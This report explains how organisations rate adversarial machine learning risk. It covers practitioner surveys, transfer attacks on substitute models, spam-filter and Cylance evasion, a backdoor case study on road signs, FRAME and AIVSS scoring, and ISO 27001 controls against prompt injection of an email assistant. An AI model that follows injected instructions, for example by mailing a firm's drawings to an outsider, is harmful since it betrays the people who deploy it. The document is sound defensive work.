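For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI-based workflows or systems. About 17 per cent said yes, but only five participants (3.6 per cent of the sample) described something that counts as adversarial machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Two of the evasion cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Others described data breaches,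 botnets and stolen computing power, or gave no usable detail.

One of the poisoning cases is more useful to an assessor than the percentages. Employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. They had a motive and an opportunity, and needed almost no knowledge of the model. An adversarial machine learning (AML) threat model would record only which labels they could change.

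Participants who considered an attack irrelevant often cited access or motive. In 14 replies about poisoning, they said that outsiders could not reach the training data, and in eight they doubted that anyone would want to attack. The figures for evasion were 11 and seven. Five replies about evasion rested on a misunderstanding, because they discussed training data, which an evasion attacker never touches.

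A year later, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, the same group (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) asked 271 practitioners what third parties could see, change or query in their AI projects. They compared the answers with the assumptions behind published attacks, taking those assumptions from existing literature surveys.

| Attack | Assumption in the papers | Practitioners' answers |
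|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | The attacker has the model and can submit inputs | 4.1% give third parties both |
| Black-box evasion | 8 of 11 papers need 100 to 1,000 queries | 34.6% meet the basic access conditions; 4.8% set a limit in that range |
| Poisoning | 13 of 16 papers alter 10 to 30% of the training data | 6.6% have publicly accessible training data; fewer than 10.7% draw 10 to 30% of it from public sources |

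Most participants set either very tight query limits or none: 36.5 per cent allowed no queries, about 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100, and a similar share set no limit. Grosse and colleagues concluded that research often makes assumptions that are too generous to the attacker, although the basic conditions for all six attacks they studied occurred in practice.

The comparison of query ranges overstates the gap. An attack that needs 1,000 queries is also possible against a service that allows 100,000 or sets no limit. Summing the survey's figures gives about 24 per cent of participants who allowed enough queries for such an attack. Poisoning is also possible when the training data is closed. Nearly half of the participants fine-tuned models from third parties, and some who kept their final dataset closed had taken most of it from public sources. An attacker could tamper with the model or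 the data before the company received it.

These percentages describe participants' projects in mid-2023 and are not probabilities of attack. Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities. Their stated margin of error of about 6 per cent is too optimistic because it assumes a random sample. They also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The engineering firm would not have qualified, because it buys all its AI. Prompt injection was not among the six attacks.

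The most recent study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little on any of this. It surveyed 12 professionals, recruited partly at a 2023 conference, and tried out two security exercises on 15 students. A background in security was associated with greater concern about adversarial machine learning among the professionals, but a background in machine learning was not. This result is fragile because the sample is so small. The two p-values for security, 0.017 and 0.035, are below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the threshold of about 0.008 given by a Bonferroni correction for the six reported tests.

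The 2022 survey also found that people who knew about AML worried more about it. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues found no significant relationship between security knowledge and how much access outsiders had. The samples differed, but the results suggest that knowledge affects how people judge the threat more than how exposed their systems are. Two assessors at the engineering firm could therefore rate the same filter differently because only one had taken a course on AML. Recording the attacker's access and motive separately gives them something more specific to compare.

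### Whether real attackers need these methods

Many AML attacks rely on gradients. A gradient shows how the model's output would respond to a small change in each part of the input, so the attacker knows which changes are worth making. Calculating it normally requires the model's weights. Critics of AML research argue that this is a poor picture of crime:

1. Real attackers seldom have the knowledge and access that the papers assume.
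2. They can reach the same ends more cheaply by simpler means.
3. Nobody has documented criminals using gradients to cause harm.
4. Most organisations can therefore give academic attacks a low priority.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports finding no incident in the AI Incident Database that stemmed from adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion. It also draws on data from a security company's phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

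The sample consists of pages that left the detector uncertain, which human experts then had to review. It would therefore miss any page altered so well that the detector confidently labelled it harmless. The study is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

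A review of 88 adversarial machine learning papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 found that only three gave any cost in dollars and none counted human labour. A 2021 phishing contest shows why labour matters. Participants had to evade a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their expertise. A criminal who pays for skilled time might well prefer the attack with more queries.

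#### Evidence since 2025

Later publications have mostly supported the claim about gradients. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, January 2025) still reported "a striking absence of documented cases" in which malicious actors had used gradient-based examples to harm production systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion detection, where outsiders normally can't query the detector but can alter traffic blindly, without any knowledge of the model. However, it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real attacks rather than doing a new search of incidents.

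In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) examined eight cases that others had presented as real or practical attacks, most of them from the ATLAS collection. They found that many lacked either a malicious attacker or a plausible reason to attack. They regard white-box attacks as generally impractical, because someone with that much access probably has easier options. For instance, an intruder in a hospital network could alter a patient's record directly instead of manipulating the scan. They consider black-box and grey-box evasion realistic, although these ratings rest partly on their judgement.

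Raff and colleagues' result also depends on their selection, which left out attacks that people carried out without algorithms. For example, Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post racist messages. Leaving out such attacks is reasonable in a paper about algorithmic attacks, but in a risk register Tay belongs under data poisoning even though the attackers used no algorithm. Prompt injection also belongs in the register, even when an attacker writes it in ordinary sentences. A lack of gradient attacks is therefore no reason for the engineering firm to lower the rating of a malicious email aimed at its assistant.

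The lack of recorded attacks is also weak evidence because the NIST workshop found gaps in monitoring, so companies may not notice the attacks they would have to report.

#### Preparing on a substitute

The main reply to the critics is that an attacker doesn't need the target's weights. The attacker can use a substitute model *g* that performs a similar task, look for a change δ such that

*g*(*x* + δ) ≠ *g*(*x*),

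and then send *x* + δ to the real model *f*. If the change also fools *f*, the attack has transferred. All the white-box work takes place on the attacker's own computer, and the target may receive a single message. The substitute can be a model with openly published weights, a purchased copy of the same product, or a model trained on the target's answers.

Attacks built on a substitute model often fail to transfer to the real target. *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023) therefore goes too far in concluding that a substitute makes the distinction between full-knowledge and black-box attacks "far less relevant". Raff and colleagues cite an experiment under realistic conditions in which grey-box attacks succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent with full knowledge. Even 33 per cent may be enough for an attacker who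 can try several times. A gang that sends three unrelated files, each with a one-in-three chance, would get at least one through about 70 per cent of the time. If the files resemble each other, a filter that catches one will probably catch the others too, and the gang's chance falls towards one in three.

An attacker can also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the most promising version and repeats the process. The procedure otherwise resembles the paper's gradient-based attack. Gradients mainly help an attacker choose which changes to try, so an attacker without them can still search, though presumably for longer.

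These replies weaken the premise about access, but only for some systems. The premise holds fairly well for a detector that a company builds and keeps to itself. It fails for a product on general sale, as one of the cases in Raff and colleagues shows. The anti-virus product Cylance was available to home users, so anyone could reverse-engineer it, find the strings it treated as signs of harmless software, and insert them into malware. Raff and colleagues accept that robust machine learning, meaning models trained to resist such changes, was one of the few workable defences in this case. The engineering firm's filter is also a product on general sale.

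The premise that attackers have easier alternatives is harder to dismiss. Malware authors can disguise their files with ready-made packing tools, and an extortion gang can telephone an employee. But the easiest route can change. Lukošiūtė and Swanda write that criminals adopt an AI technique because of lower costs, larger scale, ease of use and a better chance of evading defences. A published tool that automates the search for a transferable change could improve the technique in all four respects within weeks. The existence of easier options is a sound reason for a low rating if the assessor names the easier option and periodically checks that it is still easier.

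### A patient and a spammer

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to identify skin diseases from photographs that patients take at home. A researcher shows that tiny changes to a photograph can produce almost any diagnosis. The clinic's assessor rightly rates deliberate evasion by patients as very unlikely, because most patients want the right treatment and a false diagnosis would harm them.

Then an insurer starts compensating workers whom the classifier diagnoses with occupational dermatitis. The AI system and the researcher's success rate have not changed, but a patient can now earn money from a false diagnosis of it, so the clinic has to reassess the risk. An assessor who watches only for new model versions would miss this change.

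The patient's capability also differs from the researcher's. The researcher may have altered pixels within a small bound ε, while the patient can choose the lighting, irritate the skin before taking the picture, or send a photograph of someone else. None of this requires knowledge of the model. The argument about altering the medical record assumes an intruder who can already reach the hospital's files, so it doesn't apply to the patient, who can't edit the record but has complete control over the image.

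A single patient is unlikely to train a substitute model for one claim, but a dishonest claims agent who handles hundreds of patients might, because the effort is spread over all of them. The clinic has two risk sources with the same motive but very different resources. It should test the patient's tricks first, then the agent's more technical attack if the payments are large enough to make one worthwhile.

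Spammers have a clear motive, since evading filters is part of their business, and they were among the first targets of machine learning in security. Raff and colleagues trace the Cylance technique to the "good word" attack on spam filters, published in 2005, in which the sender adds words that the filter associates with legitimate mail. Ordinary users probe filters too. One participant in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues had seen users run a black-box attack by hand, trying different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse models and then sharing the results.

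More technical methods can also work. Raff and colleagues describe how outsiders evaded a spam filter from the security company Proofpoint. The filter wrote metadata into the emails it processed, and this metadata gave the outsiders the model outputs they needed to train a copy without breaking in.

Even so, a strong motive doesn't show which method a spammer will choose. Facebook's spam detection system, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, combines machine learning with other techniques in several layers. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries, and the verdict comes after a delay. An attacker who fools one model still has to pass the remaining layers, and can't easily tell which change made the difference. Using stolen accounts with a good reputation may be cheaper.

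At the clinic, the assessor mainly needs to establish whether anyone would gain from a wrong answer, and this can change quickly. Spammers clearly gain from the spam filter's mistakes, so there the assessor should spend the time on what the attacker can observe, how many attempts are possible and what the alternatives would require.

### One profile for the register and the test plan

The firm can combine both descriptions of an attacker in one short profile for each important risk source. The assessor copies the entries into the risk register to justify the likelihood rating, which is assigned in a separate step. The tester uses the same entries to set the conditions of the test. The table shows a profile for the extortion gang and the mail filter, with invented numbers.

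| Field | Entry | Condition for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and motive | Extortion gang that wants payment for the drawings | Success means that a working malicious file reaches an employee |
| Position | Outsider who controls a subcontractor's mailbox | The tester sends files only from such a mailbox |
| Knowledge | Name of the filter, but not the firm's settings | The tester receives the product name and no configuration files |
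| Preparation | Can buy the same filter and practise on it | The tester has a separate copy with unlimited queries |
| Live attempts | About 20 emails before someone becomes suspicious | The tester may send 20 emails to the firm's own filter |
| Possible changes | Anything that leaves the malware working | No limit on added bytes, but the file must still run |
| Resources | One skilled person for two weeks | The tester has the same time, or the report states the difference |
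| Cheaper route | Persuading an employee by telephone to install the file | A separate test covers this route |
| Basis and review | Assessor's judgement; review after a filter update or a new public attack tool | The report names the filter version and the date |

The profile separates preparation from live attempts because the gang has only 20 chances against the firm but can practise without limit beforehand, which "black-box, 20 queries" would leave out. The firm should also write a profile for a disgruntled labeller at the filter's vendor, replacing the number of emails with the share of training samples the labeller handles. The firm probably can't run that test itself, but it can use the profile to work out what to ask the vendor.

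## From attack success rates to a level of risk

An attacker profile records who might attack and under what conditions. To rate the risk, the assessor also needs a consequence and a realistic likelihood, and AML papers rarely contain either. Most report an attack success rate, which is the conditional probability that an attempt works, given that somebody attacks with the access the researchers assumed. The researchers made all the attempts themselves, so the rate does not measure how often anyone else would try.

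### Attempt, access, success, harm

For an attack to hurt an organisation, someone has to attempt it, gain the necessary access, succeed against the model, and turn that success into harm. With a vertical bar for "given", the probability of harm in one year is

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(access | attempt) × P(success | access) × P(harm | success).

Each factor assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The table uses invented estimates to apply the chain to the extortion gang and the engineering firm's mail filter.

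| Step | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | A gang tries to get an altered file past the filter this year | 10% |
| Access | It obtains a copy of the filter and a subcontractor's mailbox | 50% |
| Success | At least one of its 20 emails gets through | 60% |
| Harm | It goes on to encrypt the drawings | 20% |

The product is 0.6 per cent a year, or about once in 170 years. Suppose a 1 on the firm's likelihood scale means less than once in 100 years, and a 2 means once in 10 to 100 years. Evasion then has a likelihood of 1, which multiplied by its consequence of 5 gives a risk level of 5. An assessor who used a published attack success rate of 90 per cent as the likelihood would probably enter a 5, and the risk level would be 25, above the firm's threshold of 12. Ransomware as a whole can keep its likelihood of 3, because most gangs would use routes other than evasion.

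Only the success step resembles anything AML researchers measure, and the measured rate must be for the same attacker access as in the chain. If the 90 per cent applies to an attacker with the complete model, and the gang has a 2 per cent chance of obtaining it, this route contributes 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. The route through a purchased copy contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Multiplying the 50 per cent by the 90 per cent would be wrong because the two figures describe different attackers.

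A high success rate can be a rough sign of a high likelihood, because attackers tend to prefer methods that work. A gang that reads about a reliable attack, for example, may become more willing to try it. This supports using success rates to compare methods that the same attacker could use with similar resources. But a success rate doesn't give the number of attempts per year, which may be close to zero for an attack that nobody has a reason to make, whatever its success rate.

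### Early attempts to fit AML into ISO standards

In 2020, Breier and colleagues proposed a framework that assesses risk through an organisation's controls. An assessor scores "evaluation factors", which are protective measures for the data, the model, its execution environment and the organisation around them. Each factor has a base weight from 0 to 5 for its contribution to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a second value from 0 to 5 for its contribution to a particular asset. The assessor multiplies the two and divides the product by the total for that asset to get a relative weight. The asset's protection score is the sum of these relative weights, each multiplied by a value from 0 to 1 for how well the organisation has implemented the factor.

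In their made-up example, two measures protect the confidentiality of one asset. The products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 4 × 5 = 20, so the relative weights are 4/24 = 0.17 and 20/24 = 0.83. If the organisation implements the first measure fully and the second halfway, the protection score is about 0.58.

Because the weights for an asset always add up to 1, the score depends heavily on which measures the assessor has listed. Another asset in the example has only one measure, with a contribution of 2 out of 5, but its confidentiality score reaches the maximum of 1 once the organisation fully implements that measure. The calculation does not include the probability of an attack, and Breier and colleagues did not try the method on a real organisation. The score measures protection and is more useful for choosing controls than for analysing risk.

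In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) wanted to measure the damage from an attack on a neural network and the effort it takes the attacker. They started from ISO/IEC 27004, the measurement guide. Under its 2016 edition, an organisation chooses attributes to measure, records a base measure for each, combines these into derived measures, and compares the result with decision criteria to obtain an indicator.

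Their case study tested a backdoor in a classifier of German road signs. They poisoned half of the training data so that the model would assign images to one chosen label, and compared four common metrics before and after. Precision is the share of images given a label that belong to it, recall is the share of images belonging to a label that are given it, and the F1 score combines the two.

| Metric | Original model | Poisoned model | One minus the poisoned value |
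|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Average precision | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Average recall | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| F1 score | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The extent of damage is the sum of the last column. Schröder and Breier give it as 4.62, but the column adds up to 3.89, and four values of at most 1 can't add up to more than 4. Even the corrected sum is hard to interpret, because the four metrics overlap and largely count the same wrong labels four times. The sum measures damage to the model, not whether a car would then drive through a stop sign.

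The study measured the attacker's effort as 21 steps, 1,037 seconds, 9 per cent of the processor and about 8,138 megabytes of graphics memory. It found no common unit for these figures and concluded that readers must interpret each one separately. This caution is the study's most useful result. The attack took about 17 minutes on a desktop computer, so the need for computing power would stop almost no one. The hard part is gaining control of half the training data, which is more than most poisoning papers assume. The step count would include this as one step at most, with the same weight as choosing a backdoor pattern.

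Schröder and Breier rated the risk as critical on a three-level scale from ETSI. They had not measured any probability, although the lowest level on that scale is for attacks with a low probability.

### How FRAME calculates a risk score

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) goes further and combines the attacker's access, published success rates and the consequences for a particular system into one score from 0 to 10. It is meant for people who know their system well but have no training in adversarial machine learning.

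The system's owner first chooses one attacker, such as a customer or an outsider, and answers 33 questions. Eleven cover how severe particular consequences would be, such as wrong answers to inputs the attacker selects. Eighteen cover conditions that help or hinder the attacker, such as how easily they could alter the training data or what feedback the model gives. The last four cover the model's architecture, task, data type and field of use. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system. The answers on severity and conditions become values between 0 and 1.

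A table prepared with AML experts links each of several dozen attack variants to the conditions it needs and the consequences it can have. The rest of the calculation is automatic. The example below follows one variant, evasion prepared on a substitute model, against the engineering firm's filter. All the inputs are invented.

**Feasibility.** The score is the product of the values for the relevant conditions:

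*F*(*a*) = Score(*f*₁) × Score(*f*₂) × … × Score(*f*ₙ).

For this attack, the conditions are the amount of manual feature engineering (0.5), the checks on incoming files (0.5), the availability of similar training data (0.8) and the attacker's knowledge of the model (0.8). Their product is 0.16. FRAME then multiplies this by the ease of delivering the attack, with separate values for digital and physical delivery. Anyone can send an email, so the digital value is 1 and *F* is 0.16.

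**Scaling.** Products of many fractions become very small, so Shapira and colleagues take logarithms and rescale them across all the attacks on the same system:

Norm*F*(*a*) = (log(*F*(*a*) + ε) − min) / (max − min).

Here min and max are the lowest and highest logarithms for that system and type of delivery, and ε is a tiny number that avoids the logarithm of zero. If the most feasible attack on the filter has *F* = 0.4 and the least feasible has 0.01, the attack in the example gets log(16)/log(40), or about 0.75.

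**Success rate.** This figure comes from a dataset of attacks published since 2010 in selected journals and conferences. A language model, ChatGPT-4o, extracted the conditions and success rates from the papers. When Shapira and colleagues checked 50 random records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8. If no record matches the attack and system exactly, FRAME loosens the criteria in stages and takes a weighted average:

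*SR*(*a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*B*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *B*ᵢ is the average success rate at stage *i* and closer matches have larger weights *w*ᵢ. If close matches average 60 per cent with a weight of 2, and looser ones 30 per cent with a weight of 1, the estimate is 50 per cent.

**Likelihood.** For each type of delivery, *L* = Norm*F* × *SR*. The overall value is the chance that at least one type works:

*L*(*a*) = 1 − (1 − *L*_digital)(1 − *L*_physical).

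The filter has no physical route, so *L* = 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

**Impact.** The printed formula contains a mistake. Equation 5 of the paper gives the impact as the product of (1 − severity) over all the consequences of an attack. A severity of 0.8 then produces an impact of 0.2, and the worst possible severity produces zero. The text of the paper describes the opposite, an impact that grows with the number and severity of the consequences. One minus the product has this property:

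*I*(*a*) = 1 − (1 − Score(*i*₁)) × … × (1 − Score(*i*ₚ)).

With a single consequence of severity 0.8, the impact is 0.8. A second consequence of severity 0.5 would raise it to 0.9, whereas the printed formula would lower it to 0.1.

**Final score.** FRAME multiplies likelihood by impact and by 10, with 10 as the maximum:

*S*(*a*) = min(10 × *L*(*a*) × *I*(*a*), 10).

The attack on the filter scores 10 × 0.375 × 0.8 = 3.0. Extra rules set the score to zero when an attack is impossible, for example because it needs the model's confidence scores but the system reveals only its decisions.

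"Likelihood" has a narrower meaning in FRAME than in ISO/IEC 27005. The owner names an attacker but isn't asked whether that attacker has a motive or how often they would try. FRAME's *L* therefore covers roughly the access and success steps of the chain, and the firm has to estimate the frequency of attempts itself. FRAME's list of attacks also lacks prompt injection, so it can't be used to rate the main threat to the firm's email assistant.

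Shapira and colleagues also show how to update a score after adversarial retraining, in which developers train the model on attack examples. They multiply the old score by the attack success rate after retraining, so a rate of 30 per cent reduces a score of 6.0 to 1.8. But the old score already includes the original success rate, so this calculation counts success twice. If the original rate was 75 per cent, the new score should be 6.0 × 0.30/0.75 = 2.4. With their method, the risk would appear to fall by a quarter even if retraining left the success rate at 75 per cent.

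### The test on six systems

Shapira and colleagues applied FRAME to six systems that organisations use. The table lists the highest-ranked attack for each and the overall accuracy rating, out of 10, from a panel of three AML experts.

| System | Attacker | Highest-ranked attack | Score | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of product reviews | Fake buyer | Evasion by trial and error | 5.984 | 9 |
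| Malware detection in email | Outsider who sends emails | Evasion by trial and error | 7.48 | 9 |
| Traffic steering in a mobile network | Infected devices | Backdoor through poisoned data | 7.0 | 10 |
| Ranking of product images | Seller | Evasion by trial and error | 7.48 | 8 |
| Beam control on a satellite | Infected devices | Evasion by trial and error | 7.389 | 10 |
| Relevance of product listings | Seller | Evasion by trial and error | 5.984 | 8 |

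The developers and researchers who worked with each system agreed with the ranking in every case. On average, the experts rated the individual attacks in the top five 9.2 for the accuracy of the score and 8.9 for relevance. They also noticed that the questionnaire has no question about how many queries an attack needs, even though a large number may alert a monitoring system.

The ratings are high, but the test was easy. The experts saw FRAME's output before they judged it, and they answered as a group, so one confident member could have influenced the rest. The developers confirmed a ranking based partly on their own answers about severity. In a harder test, the experts would have ranked the attacks before seeing the scores, and the agreement between the two would then have been measured. Carrying out some of the attacks would have been an even better test.

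The experts sometimes disagreed with the list. For the product listings, they rated the relevance of the fifth attack, training data reconstruction, at only 2. FRAME also scored it very low, at about 1.5, so the list would have misled only readers who assumed that every attack in a top five was important.

Two systems have a top score of 7.48 and two have 5.984, which is exactly 0.8 times as much. The formulas would produce this pattern if the leading attack had a scaled feasibility of 1 and the same estimated success rate in all four systems, and only the severity differed. The records drawn from the literature would then not have distinguished between an email filter, an image ranker and two systems that score text. This can't be confirmed, because Shapira and colleagues kept the questionnaire answers confidential.

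### Consistent, valid and comparable results

Of the three qualities that ISO/IEC 27001 requires of repeated assessments, FRAME has most trouble with comparability, because of the scaling step.

Suppose one system has two attacks with feasibilities of 0.8 and 0.1, and another has two with feasibilities of 0.08 and 0.01. Each attack on the second system is a tenth as feasible as the corresponding attack on the first, but the scaled values are identical. The last column shows a possible alternative, a logarithmic scale that runs from 0.001 to 1 for every system.

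| Attack | Feasibility | Scaled by FRAME | Fixed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, first attack | 0.8 | 1 | 0.97 |
| System A, second attack | 0.1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| System B, first attack | 0.08 | 1 | 0.63 |
| System B, second attack | 0.01 | 0 | 0.33 |

Apart from the tiny effect of ε, this happens whenever all feasibilities change by the same factor *c*. Since log(*cF*) = log *c* + log *F*, log *c* cancels when FRAME subtracts the minimum. With a success rate of 0.5 and an impact of 0.8, the first attack on either system scores 4.0. Despite the tenfold difference, a firm that treats every risk above 3 would treat both, and a firm that accepts every risk up to 5 would accept both.

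Because of the same property, the scores would not change if the firm introduced a measure that made every attack on its filter half as feasible. The least feasible attack always gets zero, even if it is nearly as easy as the others. And if the firm adds an attack that is easier or harder than all those on the list, the existing attacks' scores change even though the filter hasn't.

The scores also depend on ε, which Shapira and colleagues describe only as small. If any attack has a feasibility of zero, the minimum is log ε, and ε affects every score between the lowest and the highest. For example, when the highest feasibility is 0.8, an attack at 0.1 scales to 0.69 if ε is one thousandth and to 0.85 if ε is one millionth.

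Consistency is less of a problem. The same answers and dataset give the same scores, while most meeting-room discussions are less repeatable. But two people may still disagree over whether altering the training data is "hard" or "very hard", and since ChatGPT rewords the questions, they may have read different versions. The firm can reduce both effects by keeping one approved version of the questionnaire and adding an example for each answer. It should also record the date of the dataset, because new papers can change the estimated success rates.

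Validity is the hardest of the three to judge. Researchers tend to publish attacks that work, so an average of published rates is probably too high for a typical attempt. Computer vision accounts for 56 per cent of the publications in the dataset and cybersecurity for only 21 per cent, which leaves fewer close matches for a mail filter. The feasibility product also depends on how the conditions are divided. Splitting one condition with a value of 0.5 into two closely related ones lowers the product to 0.25, although the attack is no harder.

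The firm could therefore use the scores to rank the attacks on one system and decide which to examine first. It shouldn't compare the scores with its acceptance threshold, or the filter's score with the assistant's. The fixed scale in the table would remove the comparability problem but not the doubts about validity. The firm still has to estimate the four steps of the chain for the attacks at the top of the ranking.

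### Vulnerability scores for AI systems

Security teams already have a scoring system with a fixed scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst chooses from set categories, such as whether the attacker needs an account or a user's help, and a published formula turns the choices into a score. A flaw's score doesn't depend on which other flaws are being scored, so a 7 on one system can be compared with a 7 on another.

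CVSS fits attacks on models less well. It has only coarse categories for the difficulty of an attack, so evasion attacks that work 5 per cent and 95 per cent of the time could receive the same score. It is also designed for specific flaws that someone can describe and usually fix, while almost every classifier can be evaded by some input. Most importantly, CVSS measures severity rather than risk, so even a score of 10 doesn't indicate how often anyone will attack a particular firm.

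OWASP is adapting CVSS to agents in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026) announced the current version on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and the security company Spektion still described it as early-stage in mid-2026. An analyst starts with a CVSS 4.0 score, adds an assessment of ten "risk amplification factors", which are properties of an agent that can make a flaw more serious, and then adjusts the result using a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. According to Spektion, the final severity is meant to reflect what the agent can do and reach in its particular environment.

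This fills part of the gap that FRAME leaves. The ten core risks in AIVSS include misusing an agent's tools and manipulating its goals and instructions. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker takes over an agent and uses its legitimate email function for a spam campaign. The firm's assistant could be abused in much the same way. An assistant that can only summarise messages should score lower than one that can search the archive and send replies, even if the same hidden instruction works on both. AIVSS is less useful for the mail filter, which isn't an agent.

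Spektion describes the starting point as the CVSS score of a published vulnerability, but an assistant's tendency to follow instructions in an email may not have an entry in any vulnerability database. Somebody at the firm would then have to score it, and two analysts could easily disagree. The mitigation factor mixes the risk before treatment with the risk after it, so the register should contain a separate score for each.

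OWASP cautions about ordinal scales, whose numbers show only order. If an analyst gives one factor 0.5 and another 1, the second is worse but not necessarily twice as bad, so sums or products of such numbers look more precise than they are. The caution also applies to FRAME's answers and to the firm's own scales from 1 to 5. It is less of a concern if each point on the likelihood scale corresponds to a stated frequency, as in the mail filter example.

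### What incident data could supply

The estimate of 0.6 per cent a year for the filter is only as good as its weakest factor. Suppose the assessors give each step a range as well:

| Step | Lowest | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 2% | 30% | 15 |
| Access | 30% | 80% | 2.7 |
| Success | 30% | 90% | 3 |
| Harm | 10% | 40% | 4 |

The result is 0.02 per cent a year if all four steps are at their lowest and 8.6 per cent if all are at their highest, a factor of 480. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because the extremes are unlikely to coincide. A perfect measurement of the success rate would narrow the range by only a factor of three. Most of the uncertainty is about attempts, and the firm needs records of real attacks to reduce it.

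To calculate a rate, the firm needs to know how many incidents occurred, how many organisations were exposed and for how long. The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, for instance, counted practitioners who described an AML incident, so it doesn't give the number of attacks per system per year. The filter's vendor is better placed to estimate a rate because it knows how many customers it has and sees suspicious files from all of them.

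If the vendor watched 500 customers for a year and found no attempt at evasion, that would be evidence that attempts are rare. At a true rate of 1 per cent per customer per year, it should have seen about five attempts, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1 per cent. That assumes the vendor notices every attempt. If it notices only one in five, it would expect to see one, and the chance of seeing none rises to about 37 per cent. The firm should therefore ask how the vendor looks for evasion before relying on an empty incident list.

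Published success rates become more useful once incidents have been counted, because the two together give an estimate of how many attacks were attempted. Incident databases mostly record attacks that worked. If three gangs got past a filter in a year, and the success rate in tests is 60 per cent, there were probably about five campaigns in all. This estimate requires test conditions similar to those of the real attacks.

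Better data would not change the decision about the filter. A likelihood anywhere from 0.02 to 8.6 per cent a year scores 1 or 2 on the firm's scale, which gives a risk level of 5 or 10, below the threshold of 12. The firm can record the range and the evidence behind each step, and focus on risks whose range crosses the threshold.

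## Choosing controls and accepting the risk that remains

The engineering firm can leave the risk of evasion against its mail filter untreated, because even the highest estimate stays below the threshold of 12. Suppose the assessors also consider an indirect prompt injection that makes the firm's email assistant send drawings to an outsider. They rate the consequence 5 but can only estimate the likelihood as 2 to 4, because the vendor publishes little about how well its model resists such instructions. The risk level is therefore between 10 and 20, and the firm decides to treat the risk because that range extends above the threshold.

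### From a risk to the statement of applicability

The firm first works out what would make the attack fail or do less harm, and settles on four measures:

- The assistant can open only the files that the employee using it may open.
- It can draft a reply, but an employee has to send it.
- A scanner checks incoming messages for hidden instructions.
- A log records which messages and documents the model read before each reply.

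The firm then compares this list with the 93 controls in Annex A. Limiting the files matches access control (5.15) and information access restriction (8.3), and the log matches logging (8.15). No control matches the scanner well. The closest is protection against malware (8.7), but it deals with malicious software, and a prompt injection may be an ordinary sentence. The comparison also shows that the list omits changes to suppliers' services (5.22). The vendor could replace the assistant's model without telling anyone, so the firm adds a contract clause requiring the vendor to announce such changes.

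The firm lists all five measures in its statement of applicability. It lists the scanner separately as a control it designed itself, and justifies it by the risk it treats. The firm can use a control that Annex A doesn't list, because a missing entry is a gap in guidance rather than a prohibition.

The gap still matters in practice because a comparison with Annex A can reveal only omissions that the annex covers. If nobody at the firm had thought of scanning for hidden instructions, the comparison would not have revealed that omission. The firm therefore also needs to compare its controls with a set written for AI.

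### How far Annex A reaches

OWASP AI Exchange's *1. General controls* is a free starting point. It pairs many of its controls with the nearest one in ISO/IEC 27002 and notes what the ISO control doesn't cover. The table combines such notes with the titles of the Annex A controls.

| Threat | Annex A controls that help | Measures that Annex A does not name |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Inventory (5.9), supply chain security (5.21), separation of environments (8.31), monitoring (8.16) | Checking samples against stored hashes; training methods that tolerate some bad samples; regular tests on protected test data |
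| Model extraction | Access control (5.15), logging (8.15), monitoring (8.16) | Query limits for each user; hiding confidence scores; detecting suspicious series of queries |
| Evasion | Changes to supplier services (5.22), malware protection (8.7), monitoring (8.16) | Adversarial training; distorting inputs before the model sees them; several models that decide together |
| Prompt injection | Privileged access (8.2), access restriction (8.3), logging (8.15) | Separating outside text from instructions; scanning inputs and outputs; fewer permissions once outside text arrives |

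The firm can carry out few of the measures in the last column for its filter, because the vendor trains the model. It can ask the vendor about the rest.

Some controls need to be interpreted differently when a system contains a model. Separation of environments (control 8.31) normally keeps real data out of development, where programmers can use invented records. But model developers need the real data, so the most sensitive copy may be in the development environment. OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats* therefore rates the control as only partly sufficient and recommends further divisions within that environment. For instance, people who write the application may need to read the training data but not change it.

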